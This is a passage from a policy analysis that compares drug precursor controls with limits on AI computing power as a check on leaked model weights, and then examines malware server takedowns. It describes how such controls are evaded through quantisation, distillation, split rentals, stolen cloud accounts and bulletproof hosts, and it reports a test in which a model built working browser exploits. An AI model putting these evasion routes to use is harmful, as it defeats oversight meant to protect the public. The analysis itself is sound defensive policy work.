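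Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and that some other change could have affected both countries. Liu considers a supply shock plausible but warns against treating the claim that China reduced American deaths as settled.

### Whether the shortage explains the fall in deaths

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the purity evidence by region. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national figure for powder purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%. Deaths fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, though they should have risen if purity were driving them. They rose only in the West, by 9%. Over the following year, purity fell by more than half, and deaths fell by 44–49% in every region.

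The purity figures may also be unreliable. In 2023 the DEA began focusing its tests on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy, so part of the apparent rise and fall in purity may reflect which samples the agency tested. Dasgupta and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.63 between overdose deaths and consumer price inflation, higher than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. Inflation does not directly cause overdoses, so the comparison shows how easily two measures that rose and fell around the pandemic can appear connected.

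This is a strong objection to using the DEA's national purity figures as proof of a shortage, but a weaker one to the idea that there was a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues analysed periods of only 15 and 12 months and had no regional purity figures. Their statistical tests do not account for the complaints on Reddit. Dasgupta and colleagues also cite data from Toronto, where opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, long before the supposed shortage. However, the sharper declines there came in 2024.

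Urine tests on people in treatment for drug addiction avoid the DEA's sampling problem. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) found that fentanyl concentrations in these tests fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026.

*Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found that fentanyl levels fell each year from 2023 to 2025 among people entering a Chicago treatment programme, while levels of morphine, often a sign of heroin use, stayed stable. If fentanyl levels had fallen simply because patients chose to cut back on opioids, morphine levels should have fallen too.

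Fentanyl therefore probably became scarcer or weaker in much of the country, but nobody knows how much of the fall in deaths this explains. More people were carrying naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and treatment had become easier to get. Dasgupta and colleagues add that fewer people were starting to use illegal opioids. The researchers Burke and Jalal suggest that the pandemic brought forward the deaths of many of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk afterwards, according to a post by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the drug war.

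Even if the shortage caused only part of the decline in deaths, it could have saved many lives. If deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs had stayed at their 2023 level, almost 60,000 more people would have died in 2024 and 2025 combined. This calculation uses the provisional estimate of 38,084 deaths for 2025 that Liu cites. If the shortage accounts for only a fifth of this reduction, it prevented about 12,000 deaths.

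### Whether the decline has lasted

Nationally, overdose deaths from all drugs are still falling, but more slowly. They fell by 24% in 2024. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) estimates a further fall of almost 14% in 2025, to 69,973. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) puts the total for the year to March 2026 at nearly 68,000, 12% lower than a year earlier.

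The decline in deaths has therefore lasted almost three years, about twice as long as the methamphetamine market took to recover after 1995. Drug producers have often adjusted quickly to new restrictions, and Driscoll notes in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026) that this decline has lasted longer than experts expected. But the shortage itself may have been shorter, because some of the other causes of the decline may have continued after supply recovered.

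The West shows that supply can recover. Tanz and colleagues found that fentanyl concentrations in patients there fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, to about 50% above their early 2023 level. In 2025, overdose deaths rose by at least 10% in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado.

Western users also moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is generally stronger. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the share of fentanyl deaths with evidence of powder rose by 74%, while the share with evidence of pills fell by 72%. This suggests that traffickers serving the West no longer had to make do with weak fentanyl. It doesn't prove that producers found new precursors, because the West may simply have made the change later than other regions.

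Some producers are also turning to other drugs. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a federally funded laboratory had identified 27 new drugs in 2025 and another 23 in less than five months of 2026. One was a synthetic opioid that may be up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. If drugs like this replace fentanyl, successful controls on fentanyl precursors could put users in greater danger.

### Why some controls had larger effects

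| Measure | Who had to comply | Alternatives for producers or users | Effect on use or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US action of 1995 | Suppliers in a concentrated market | Precursors that the rules did not cover | Hospital admissions fell 50%, then largely recovered within 18 months |
| US state limits, 2004–2006 | Shops and their customers | Drugs from Mexico | No significant change |
| Mississippi's prescription law, 2010 | Pharmacies and their customers | Drugs from Mexico | No change in price, and no data on use |
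| Czech restrictions from 2009 | Pharmacies and their customers | Medicines from neighbouring countries | No fall in arrests or poisonings |
| Chinese measures from 2023 | Chemical companies and online marketplaces | Other source countries and other opioids | Deaths fell sharply, but the cause is disputed |

The methamphetamine precursors that the US targeted in 1995 require a complex industrial process, so few companies could make them. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the action's success to this concentration of suppliers. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes their warning that this success "may be difficult to replicate" for cocaine, heroin and other drugs with less centralised supplies.

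A concentrated industry helps only if the government regulates the industry itself. The medicines in American pharmacies came from the same concentrated industry, but the state laws regulated thousands of shops and millions of customers. Organised groups got round the limits by sending many people to buy small amounts. Petruželka and Barták cite a later study in which Cunningham and Liu found that controls on the precursors used by large producers had reduced methamphetamine arrests, at least for a while, but controls aimed at small producers had not.

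Evidence on cocaine suggests that precursor controls can also work for drugs that are not synthetic. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* cites evidence that American chemical controls in 1989 and 2006 reduced the availability of cocaine, though again only temporarily. Producers need processing chemicals even when the drug comes from a plant, so governments may find another point in the supply chain with few suppliers. AI chips also come from few companies, but they are not used up the way precursors are.

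A government that wants a control must be able to enforce it or persuade another government to do so. American officials could act against domestic suppliers in 1995, but they need China's cooperation to limit precursors from Chinese companies. Liu gives an example of what cooperation can achieve. In 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against the chemical company Hubei Aoks, and Chinese authorities told the prosecutors that China had made arrests and dissolved the company. One case does not show that China enforces its rules consistently, and Liu stresses that putting a chemical on a controlled list does not by itself stop its sale.

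Cooperation can also depend on diplomacy. Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026) reports that China began requiring permits for exports of 18 drug-making chemicals to North America in September 2026, days before Presidents Xi and Trump were due to meet. A government that tightens controls to improve relations could relax them if relations worsen.

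Even when a government cooperates, production may just move elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* reports that after China banned fentanyl-related drugs as a class in 2019, production for the American market shifted to Mexico. It also names India as the other main source of fentanyl precursors. If Indian companies can replace Chinese suppliers, cooperation from China alone will have a limited effect.

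The concentration of supply seems to affect the size of the initial shortage, while the availability of substitutes affects how long it lasts. In 1995 producers lost much of their supply at once but found alternatives within months. American lawmakers responded much more slowly, passing precursor laws in 1988, 1993, 1996 and 2000 and restricting the sale of cold medicines nationwide only in 2006. These measures came three to six years apart, but the effects that Cunningham and Liu measured had mostly disappeared within two years, so producers could adapt well before the next law.

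Regulators could respond faster if they could add new chemicals to a list without a new law, but they would first need to notice that producers had switched chemicals. Driscoll reports that Vangelov and colleagues worry about this because the US has weakened its systems for monitoring drug markets. Forum posts and tests on patients might reveal a change earlier than death statistics, which take months to compile.

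### The costs for lawful users

Retail controls affect many people who have no connection with the illegal drug trade. People buying cold medicine have to show identification, and under Mississippi's law they needed a prescription. Shops have to store the medicine securely and keep records. Controls on manufacturers affect fewer people directly, but Liu points out that the chemical industry that supplies fentanyl precursors also supplies makers of medicines, plastics, textiles and electronics. Delays or refusals could affect many lawful businesses.

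Reuter and Caulkins argue that these costs may continue long after producers have adapted. Suppose a control's monthly benefit starts at ten times its monthly cost and halves every three months. After ten months, its monthly cost exceeds its monthly benefit. After about three and a half years, its total cost exceeds its total benefit.

This is a good reason to review precursor controls regularly, but not to repeal every control whose effect has faded, because producers may return to their old source once it becomes available again. Cunningham and colleagues note that the number of small American laboratories rose again after Mexico restricted precursor imports in 2008 and 2009, apparently because supplies from Mexico had become harder to get. Removing the American limits then could have made it easier to return to domestic production, even though earlier studies had found that those limits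 did not reduce use.

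## Computing power as the scarce input for a leaked model

A leaked model is useless without computing power, like a drug recipe without ingredients. Few companies make the most powerful AI chips, so governments can license their sale much as they license the sale of chemicals used to make drugs. They can also regulate the cloud companies that rent chips by the hour. How much these controls would restrict the use of a leaked model depends on how many chips its users need and what they can use instead.

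### How many chips one copy needs

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but the size of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, is public. Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion parameters. The memory needed to hold them is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

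Developers often store weights at one or two bytes per parameter. Quantisation to four bits reduces this to half a byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the cloud company Spheron.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed | Whole eight-chip servers | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,506 GB | 19 | 3 | $48 |
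| 1 | 753 GB | 10 | 2 | $32 |
| ½ | 377 GB | 5 | 1 | $16 |

The last column assumes that the user rents whole servers at $2 per chip per hour, the price shawwn quoted in 2023. Doubling the price would double the totals. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, but a single server running the half-byte version would have about 263 gigabytes left for that.

Quantisation seems to reduce quality little, if at all. In its maker's test on 198 difficult science questions, each asked four times, the four-bit *GLM-5.3-W4A8* got 90.28% right and the official one-byte version 89.65%, a difference of five answers out of 792. The test ran on eight H20s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with earlier US export rules. Short questions may not reveal errors that build up over a long task, but the result suggests that people with modest hardware lose little quality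 by using a four-bit version. The model card lists 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3, so users of a popular leaked model probably wouldn't have to wait long for one.

A leaked model could be much larger than GLM-5.3. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up 2,500 gigabytes. Including working memory, it would need about five servers, at $80 an hour.

Buying the chips is harder than renting them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. At that average price, eight chips would cost about $270,000. Someone without that much money can keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory and accept much slower answers.

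### One user and thousands of agents

A single copy can do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At $16 an hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about two and a half days. To detect so small an order, a licensing system would probably have to check almost everyone who rents a server.

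Running thousands of agents, each working on its own scam or searching for its own target, takes far more computing power. Suppose one eight-chip server can run 20 agents at once. Running 10,000 agents would then require 500 servers, or 4,000 chips, at a cost of $8,000 an hour or about $70 million a year. Few criminals could pay that, and a cloud company would have good reason to ask who wanted 4,000 chips. The chips might also be hard to get. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for the text that models process and produce is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

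Computing power limits how widely someone can misuse a leaked model much more than whether they can misuse it at all. A shortage of it hinders a spammer, who needs volume, more than someone who needs only one working attack.

Individuals pay much less when a lawful company runs the model for them. Featherless, which sells access to GLM-5.3, charges $4.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model writes. At 115 tokens a second, the speed given in Z.ai's model card, an agent writing continuously would cost about $1.80 an hour, plus a charge for the text it reads. The price is low because many customers share each copy of the model. If no company would host a leaked model, someone using it alone would have to pay for the whole server, roughly nine times as much. That is still only $16 an hour, but the user would also have to set up the server, which would deter some casual users.

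### Licences, identity checks and controls in chips

| Control | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to export chips | Chip makers and resellers | US law, which the government has expanded since October 2022 |
| Licences for remote access to chips | Exporters and data-centre operators | US law since 19 November 2026 |
| Identity checks on remote users | Buyers of certain chips in China | A condition of some US export licences |
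| Location checks and usage limits in chips | Chip makers | Proposals, untested at scale |
| Checks on which model a customer runs | Cloud companies | Proposals, untested at scale |
| Duties on firms that sell access to models | Companies that host models | Some liability under EU law, while checks on a model's origin remain an idea |

The United States requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most powerful AI chips to China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It used to presume that it would refuse applications to send these chips to China, but now considers each one on its merits.

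Until November, Chinese companies could avoid the export rules by renting chips in another country. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says operators must also get a licence if they start serving such companies later. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products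 or posts.

"Significant" has a numerical definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or across several linked ones. The score for a chip is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this gives:

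1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can therefore supply about 758 H100s to such companies without a licence under this part of the rule. That is enough for 94 eight-chip servers, which could run nearly 1,900 agents under the earlier assumption of 20 per server. BIS chose a threshold suited to companies that train or run advanced models on a large scale, and someone with one leaked model would be far below it. The rule also doesn't cover a British or American criminal renting chips at home.

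The same rule formally abolished the unenforced January 2025 export controls on model weights, so the government now controls the machines that run a model but not exports of its weights.

Congress may also restrict renting chips to Chinese users. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would do this. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed the bill as still pending on 4 December. It also reports that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

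Some export licences already require identity checks. The law firm alert *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an applicant must describe how the buyer checks its own customers, to prevent military users from getting remote access. The applicant must also list the remote users it expects in China and several other countries. Extending such checks to everyone who rents an AI server would help investigators trace someone after an attack, and might discourage people who would otherwise rent one anonymously. But an identity check does not reveal what a customer plans to do, and a person with no criminal record would pass. Criminals could also split their rentals among several people, as drug producers split their purchases of cold medicine when shops limited sales.

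Other proposals would put controls in the chips themselves. Gomes lists chips that can verify their location, limit unapproved workloads or allow only one copy of a model to run. To check location, a trusted server could send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China, but not a leaked model running in a London data centre on chips that are supposed to be there.

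A limit on how many chips can work together would also hinder running leaked models less than training new ones. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but agents can run on separate servers that each hold a copy of the model. Someone with 500 such servers could run 10,000 agents without linking more than eight chips together.

Controls may be more practical to enforce on companies that sell access to hosted models. Gomes notes that firms deploying modified models face product liability under EU law, which gives them a reason to avoid dangerous models but takes effect only after someone is harmed. Under the EU's guidelines on general-purpose AI, companies take on a developer's duties only if they change a model significantly, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count. A simple additional duty would be for hosts to compare the weights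 they run with a summary supplied by the developer of a leaked model. Hosts already have the weights, so they could use the comparison methods developed for sites that distribute models.

### Smuggled chips and stolen accounts

Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip was where it should have been, the case shows how hard it is to keep track of chips, and a government might want to locate just eight particular ones.

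Other evidence of smuggling does not depend on Megaspeed. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips in about eight months. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China.

The public evidence for SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt total comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers, but the servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which fits AI servers much better. The public figures alone can't confirm the total,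 and SemiAnalysis sells data on this market.

In November 2026, American officials put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). By then Megaspeed had been importing chips for about three years. The new rule seems to have affected large suppliers faster. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related data centres. The rule was two weeks old at the time, so nobody can yet say how much of this trade will move elsewhere.

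Smuggling matters most if a state steals the weights of a powerful model and wants to run many copies. Suppose the United States cut off China's access to all smuggled and rented chips, and China lost half its computing power as a result. If China's remaining capacity then grew at the global rate, it would recover its original capacity in about seven months. The real delay could be longer, because China would also lose future supplies from those sources. Even seven months could be valuable if the stolen model was much more capable than China's other models.

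Ordinary criminals in countries without export restrictions can get chips without smugglers, by renting them under their own names or breaking into someone else's cloud account. In the thefts of hosted model access that Greig described, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day. That sum would rent about 260 eight-chip servers for a day, if the stolen account allowed such a large order. Identity checks would not stop this kind of theft, because the account belongs to a real company that has already passed them. Spending limits and alerts about unusual orders would probably do more, and would also protect the victim from the bill.

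### Smaller models and growing capacity

Distillation can also reduce the computing power needed to use a large model's abilities. One person with enough chips could distil a leaked model into a smaller one that many others could run. In an early, lawful example that Kembery gives, Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook questions written by GPT-3.5, and they matched or beat rivals with about twice as many parameters on standard tests. A small model trained this way may not keep the abilities that made the original dangerous, particularly on long tasks. If it does keep them, restrictions on the chips needed to run the original would no longer matter much.

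The model needed for a given level of ability can also get smaller without anybody copying a leaked one. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* dates that 753-billion-parameter model to June 2026. Ten weeks later Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and performs better than GLM-5.2, according to Vultr, a cloud company that sells access to it. At half a byte per parameter, the smaller model's weights would take up 160 gigabytes, so three H100s could hold them and leave some room for working memory. It also uses only 18 billion parameters for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Vultr has an interest in praising the model, but even a rough match in quality would mean that the number of chips needed for that level of ability had fallen by about half in one summer.

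The world's supply of chips is growing quickly, according to three estimates from Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total computing power available has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

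This growth would help a government that wanted controls built into new chips. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up 60–70% of it. Controls in every new chip would therefore cover most of the world's computing power within about a year of the first sales. By comparison, New York's printer-blocking law could take several years to reach half the printers in use.

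The older chips would remain, though. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 of the largest sites, some still under construction, represent the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total equivalent to about 44 million H100s. Running one copy of GLM-5.3 takes eight. Controls in new chips could eventually make it difficult to run a very large illicit operation, but the existing stock could supply small ones for as long as the hardware lasts.

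### Telling which model a customer runs

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, how much electricity they use and how much data goes in and out, but none of this identifies the model the customer is running. A company running GLM-5.3 for its programmers and a criminal running a leaked model of the same size could look almost identical.

In principle, a chip could report what it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a customer loads a model, the chip hashes the file and signs the hash with that key. The cloud company can then check the signature and compare the hash with a list.

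A list of banned models would be easy to evade, because any change to a model gives it a new hash. A list of approved models would be much harder to evade, but everyone who adapted a model would have to register the new version before running it. Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models, and companies have many more that they never publish. Gomes accepts that a workable system would have to make attestation work at scale, deal with older hardware and protect civil liberties.

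Comparing the weights themselves would catch most altered copies, but cloud companies would need access to every customer's weights to do it. A hospital may have trained a model on patient records, and an AI company's weights may be its most valuable secret. A dishonest employee or a hacker could use that access to steal weights and cause another leak.

Some customers already use confidential computing, which encrypts data in a chip's memory so that even the cloud company cannot read it. Gomes recommends it to prevent the theft of weights. The same encryption would hide stolen weights from the company whose chips were running them.

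A better compromise might be to make the comparison inside the protected chip and tell the cloud company only whether the model matched a known leak. Customers would still have to trust whoever wrote the checking software and compiled the list of leaks, since a government could add models it disliked for other reasons. The check would also miss a distilled model, because its weights would not resemble those of the leaked one.

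### How chips compare with precursors

The 1995 action against methamphetamine precursors had a large effect partly because few companies made the precursors. The supply of AI chips is similarly concentrated, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States. American officials can therefore regulate much of the world's supply at home, without the Chinese cooperation they need to restrict fentanyl precursors. The rental market is less concentrated, so checking everyone who rents a server would be more like regulating pharmacies. Pharmacy regulation closed many small methamphetamine laboratories but had no clear effect on drug use.

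People who rent computing power, like drug producers, need a continuing supply, so closing an account could interrupt an operation, at least until the user opened another account. Chips that someone already owns are more like 3D printers, because new restrictions on sales do not affect them.

The comparison between computing power and drug precursors is weakest on substitutes. A methamphetamine producer who lost access to the usual precursor needed another suitable chemical. Someone running a leaked model can quantise it, use older chips, accept slower answers or switch to a smaller model. These options are all available now, so restricting computing power would probably not give defenders even the few months that methamphetamine producers took to adapt after 1995. A large operation has fewer options, because running 10,000 agents on slow or scattered hardware takes many more machines and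 much more work.

Rapid growth in computing power would also weaken a restriction that worked at first. Suppose a control kept illicit users away from 90% of the world's capacity to run agents. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and illicit users could still reach a tenth of it, that tenth would equal today's total after about 18 months. Lawful demand would also grow, so illicit users might have to pay more for their share. But the restriction would have to tighten every year to keep the amount available for misuse constant.

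The burden on lawful users would depend on which chips and customers the control covered. The new US rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet its reporting requirements. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the type of chip that AI models need. Hospitals and universities in the other countries already depend on foreign providers, and they would have the fewest alternatives if licences were slow or identity checks excluded them.

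## Shutting down servers and services that run illicit tools: malware markets

If someone runs a leaked model on a rented server, the server's owner can switch it off. Much of the market for malware (software that breaks into, spies on or damages other people's computers) is vulnerable in the same way. Many buyers never get a copy of the code and instead pay a subscription to use the seller's servers. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), eight of the ten most common infostealers (programs that copy passwords and other personal data) operate this way.

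Criminals who have their own copy of the malware usually still need a command server, which sends instructions to infected computers and collects the stolen data. Police and companies cannot recall the code, but they can look for these servers and the websites that customers use. They can then ask the hosting company to disconnect them, or they can seize the websites' domain names.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

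Cobalt Strike is probably the closest parallel to a leaked model. It is a commercial program developed in 2012 that lets security testers imitate an attack on a client's network. The tester installs a small program called a beacon on one of the client's computers and controls it from a command server. Criminals use cracked copies, which work without a licence, to control victims' computers in the same way. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* notes that Microsoft has found state-linked groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies. Experts have also seen the tool used in dozens of ransomware attacks on healthcare institutions.

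Like leaked weights, cracked copies of Cobalt Strike circulate against the owner's will, and Fortra, the security company that bought the tool in 2020, cannot recall them. But a Cobalt Strike server has to exchange messages with infected computers over the internet, so security companies can search for machines that behave like one. Users can disguise the messages as ordinary web traffic, but many use the same disguise. Recorded Future found that about half of the Cobalt Strike servers with customised traffic imitated jQuery, a piece of code used by millions of websites.

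Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which healthcare organisations use to share information about security threats, began a joint campaign in 2023, and that March a federal court in New York allowed them to act against the servers and domain names behind attacks. When they find a cracked copy running, they notify the hosting company, repeat the notice until the server goes offline and then watch for its return. Fortra also reports that the partners seized more than 200 domain names and redirected their traffic, which cut the attackers off from the computers they had infected.

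In the summer of 2024, Operation Morpheus, a three-year police investigation led by the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline. This shows that most hosts will act on a request from the police. It is little guide to how much misuse stopped, because a criminal who still has Cobalt Strike can rent another server. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline* pointed out that older and malicious versions of the software were still available online.

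In early 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of its product seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The announcement doesn't include the underlying counts, and Fortra has an interest in showing that the product is under control.

### Testing the 80% figure

Spamhaus, which tracks malicious activity on the internet, publishes its own counts of command servers. The series below starts with the two quarters in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q4 2023*. Sliver is a free, open-source tool for the same kind of security testing.

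| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Command servers of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 15,226 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 14,248 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 13,720 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 17,258 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 21,425 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 14,952 |

When Fortra announced its 80% fall, Spamhaus was finding only 27% fewer Cobalt Strike servers than in late 2023. The main drop, which Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) put at 41%, came before the Morpheus takedowns. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) recorded a 12% rise in the six months after the takedowns. The count might have risen further without them, but there is no sign that they reduced it.

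The table begins some months after the campaign did, so it could miss an early success, but not one large enough to bring the total fall to 80%. If 4,107 servers remained after an 80% fall, Spamhaus would have had to find more than 20,000 Cobalt Strike servers in an earlier half-year. In the first half of 2023, it found 16,796 command servers of all kinds.

The two organisations may have measured different things. Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over six months, whereas Fortra may have counted those running at one time. Suppose criminals keep setting up new servers at the same rate, but each server survives two weeks instead of ten. The number running on any given day would fall by 80%, but the six-month count would not change.

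Fortra reports that the average time from detection to takedown has fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike servers stayed online for much less time than servers for Viper, a rival tool. The campaign therefore probably shortened the life of each server much more than it reduced the number that criminals set up. A quick takedown can interrupt an attack in progress, but an attacker who needs a server for only a few days may finish first.

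The Spamhaus figures did show an 80% fall, but a year late. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) found 1,110 Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2026, 80% fewer than in late 2023 and 68% fewer than in the previous six months. Spamhaus leaves open whether enforcement or a change of tactics caused the fall. Command servers of all kinds fell by 30% at the same time, so part of the decline was not specific to Cobalt Strike.

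Many users seem to have switched tools. Sliver gained 1,104 servers in that half-year, equal to nearly half of the 2,341 that Cobalt Strike lost. Since late 2023, the number of Cobalt Strike servers has fallen by 80%, but the combined count for the two tools has fallen by 36%, and the total number of command servers by only 2%.

Recorded Future's data show a similar general trend but differ from Spamhaus's on Sliver. Recorded Future detected slightly less Cobalt Strike in 2025, and the tool's share of command servers linked to security-testing software fell from about two-thirds to just over half, partly because the company was tracking more tools. Sliver lost its place in Recorded Future's ranking to another tool, RedGuard, in the same year that Spamhaus saw Sliver grow quickly. Cobalt Strike was still among the ten malware families that people most often submitted for analysis in the first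 half of 2026, according to Recorded Future (2026).

The rise of Sliver matters for leaked models because Sliver, like an open-weight model, is lawful and free. Nobody needs to crack it, and no company has Fortra's commercial reason to pursue people who misuse it. If an open-weight model can do roughly what a leaked one does, shutting down the servers that run the leaked model will push some users to the open-weight one, and the leaked model's developer has no claim against them for using it.

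### Taking down a whole malware operation

Police have also tried to disable entire families of malware. In August 2023 the FBI took control of the servers behind Qakbot, which criminals used to install other malware on infected computers. Spamhaus found 82% fewer Qakbot servers in the last quarter of that year than in the quarter before, and a year later Qakbot had left its list of the 20 most common families. However, one of Qakbot's main users, a group linked to the Conti ransomware gang, switched to other malware, first trying DarkGate and then settling on Pikabot. Pikabot entered Spamhaus's top 20 with 198 servers in the same quarter that Qakbot lost 652.

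LummaC2, an infostealer, survived better. Before Microsoft and several police forces acted against LummaC2 in May 2025, its operators routinely hid their servers behind Cloudflare, a large American company that protects websites. Recorded Future found that they then moved to hosts that cater to criminals. LummaC2 remained the most common infostealer of 2025, with more than 35% of detected servers, although many of those servers predate the takedown.

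Results in other cases vary too much for any one to be representative. Latrodectus, which also installs other malware, dropped out of the Spamhaus list after a takedown in May 2025. It returned with 370 servers in the second half of the year, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026), and had dropped out again by June 2026. Rhadamanthys, an infostealer that police disrupted in November 2025, fell from 604 servers to fewer than 65, a drop of at least 89%, although nobody was arrested for running it. That is the most encouraging result in the series, but it covers just over half a year.

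Notices work worst against bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints and attract customers for that reason. One of them, Stark Industries, entered the ranking of networks by newly detected command servers in second place in the first half of 2026, with 931. Recorded Future reports that such hosts often survive sanctions by rebranding. They could also run a leaked model, but they would need powerful AI chips, which are harder to get than the ordinary servers that malware uses.

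### The LockBit ransomware takedown

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. The developers often rent their software and servers to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and other forces took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. Its operators were back online within a week, but in May the NCA reported that LockBit had 69 active affiliates, down from 194, and that its monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%.

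The affiliates who left LockBit did not necessarily quit ransomware. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* follows one of them from LockBit to three other ransomware gangs, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen. Silent Push found the affiliate's Cobalt Strike server in February 2026, two years after the takedown.

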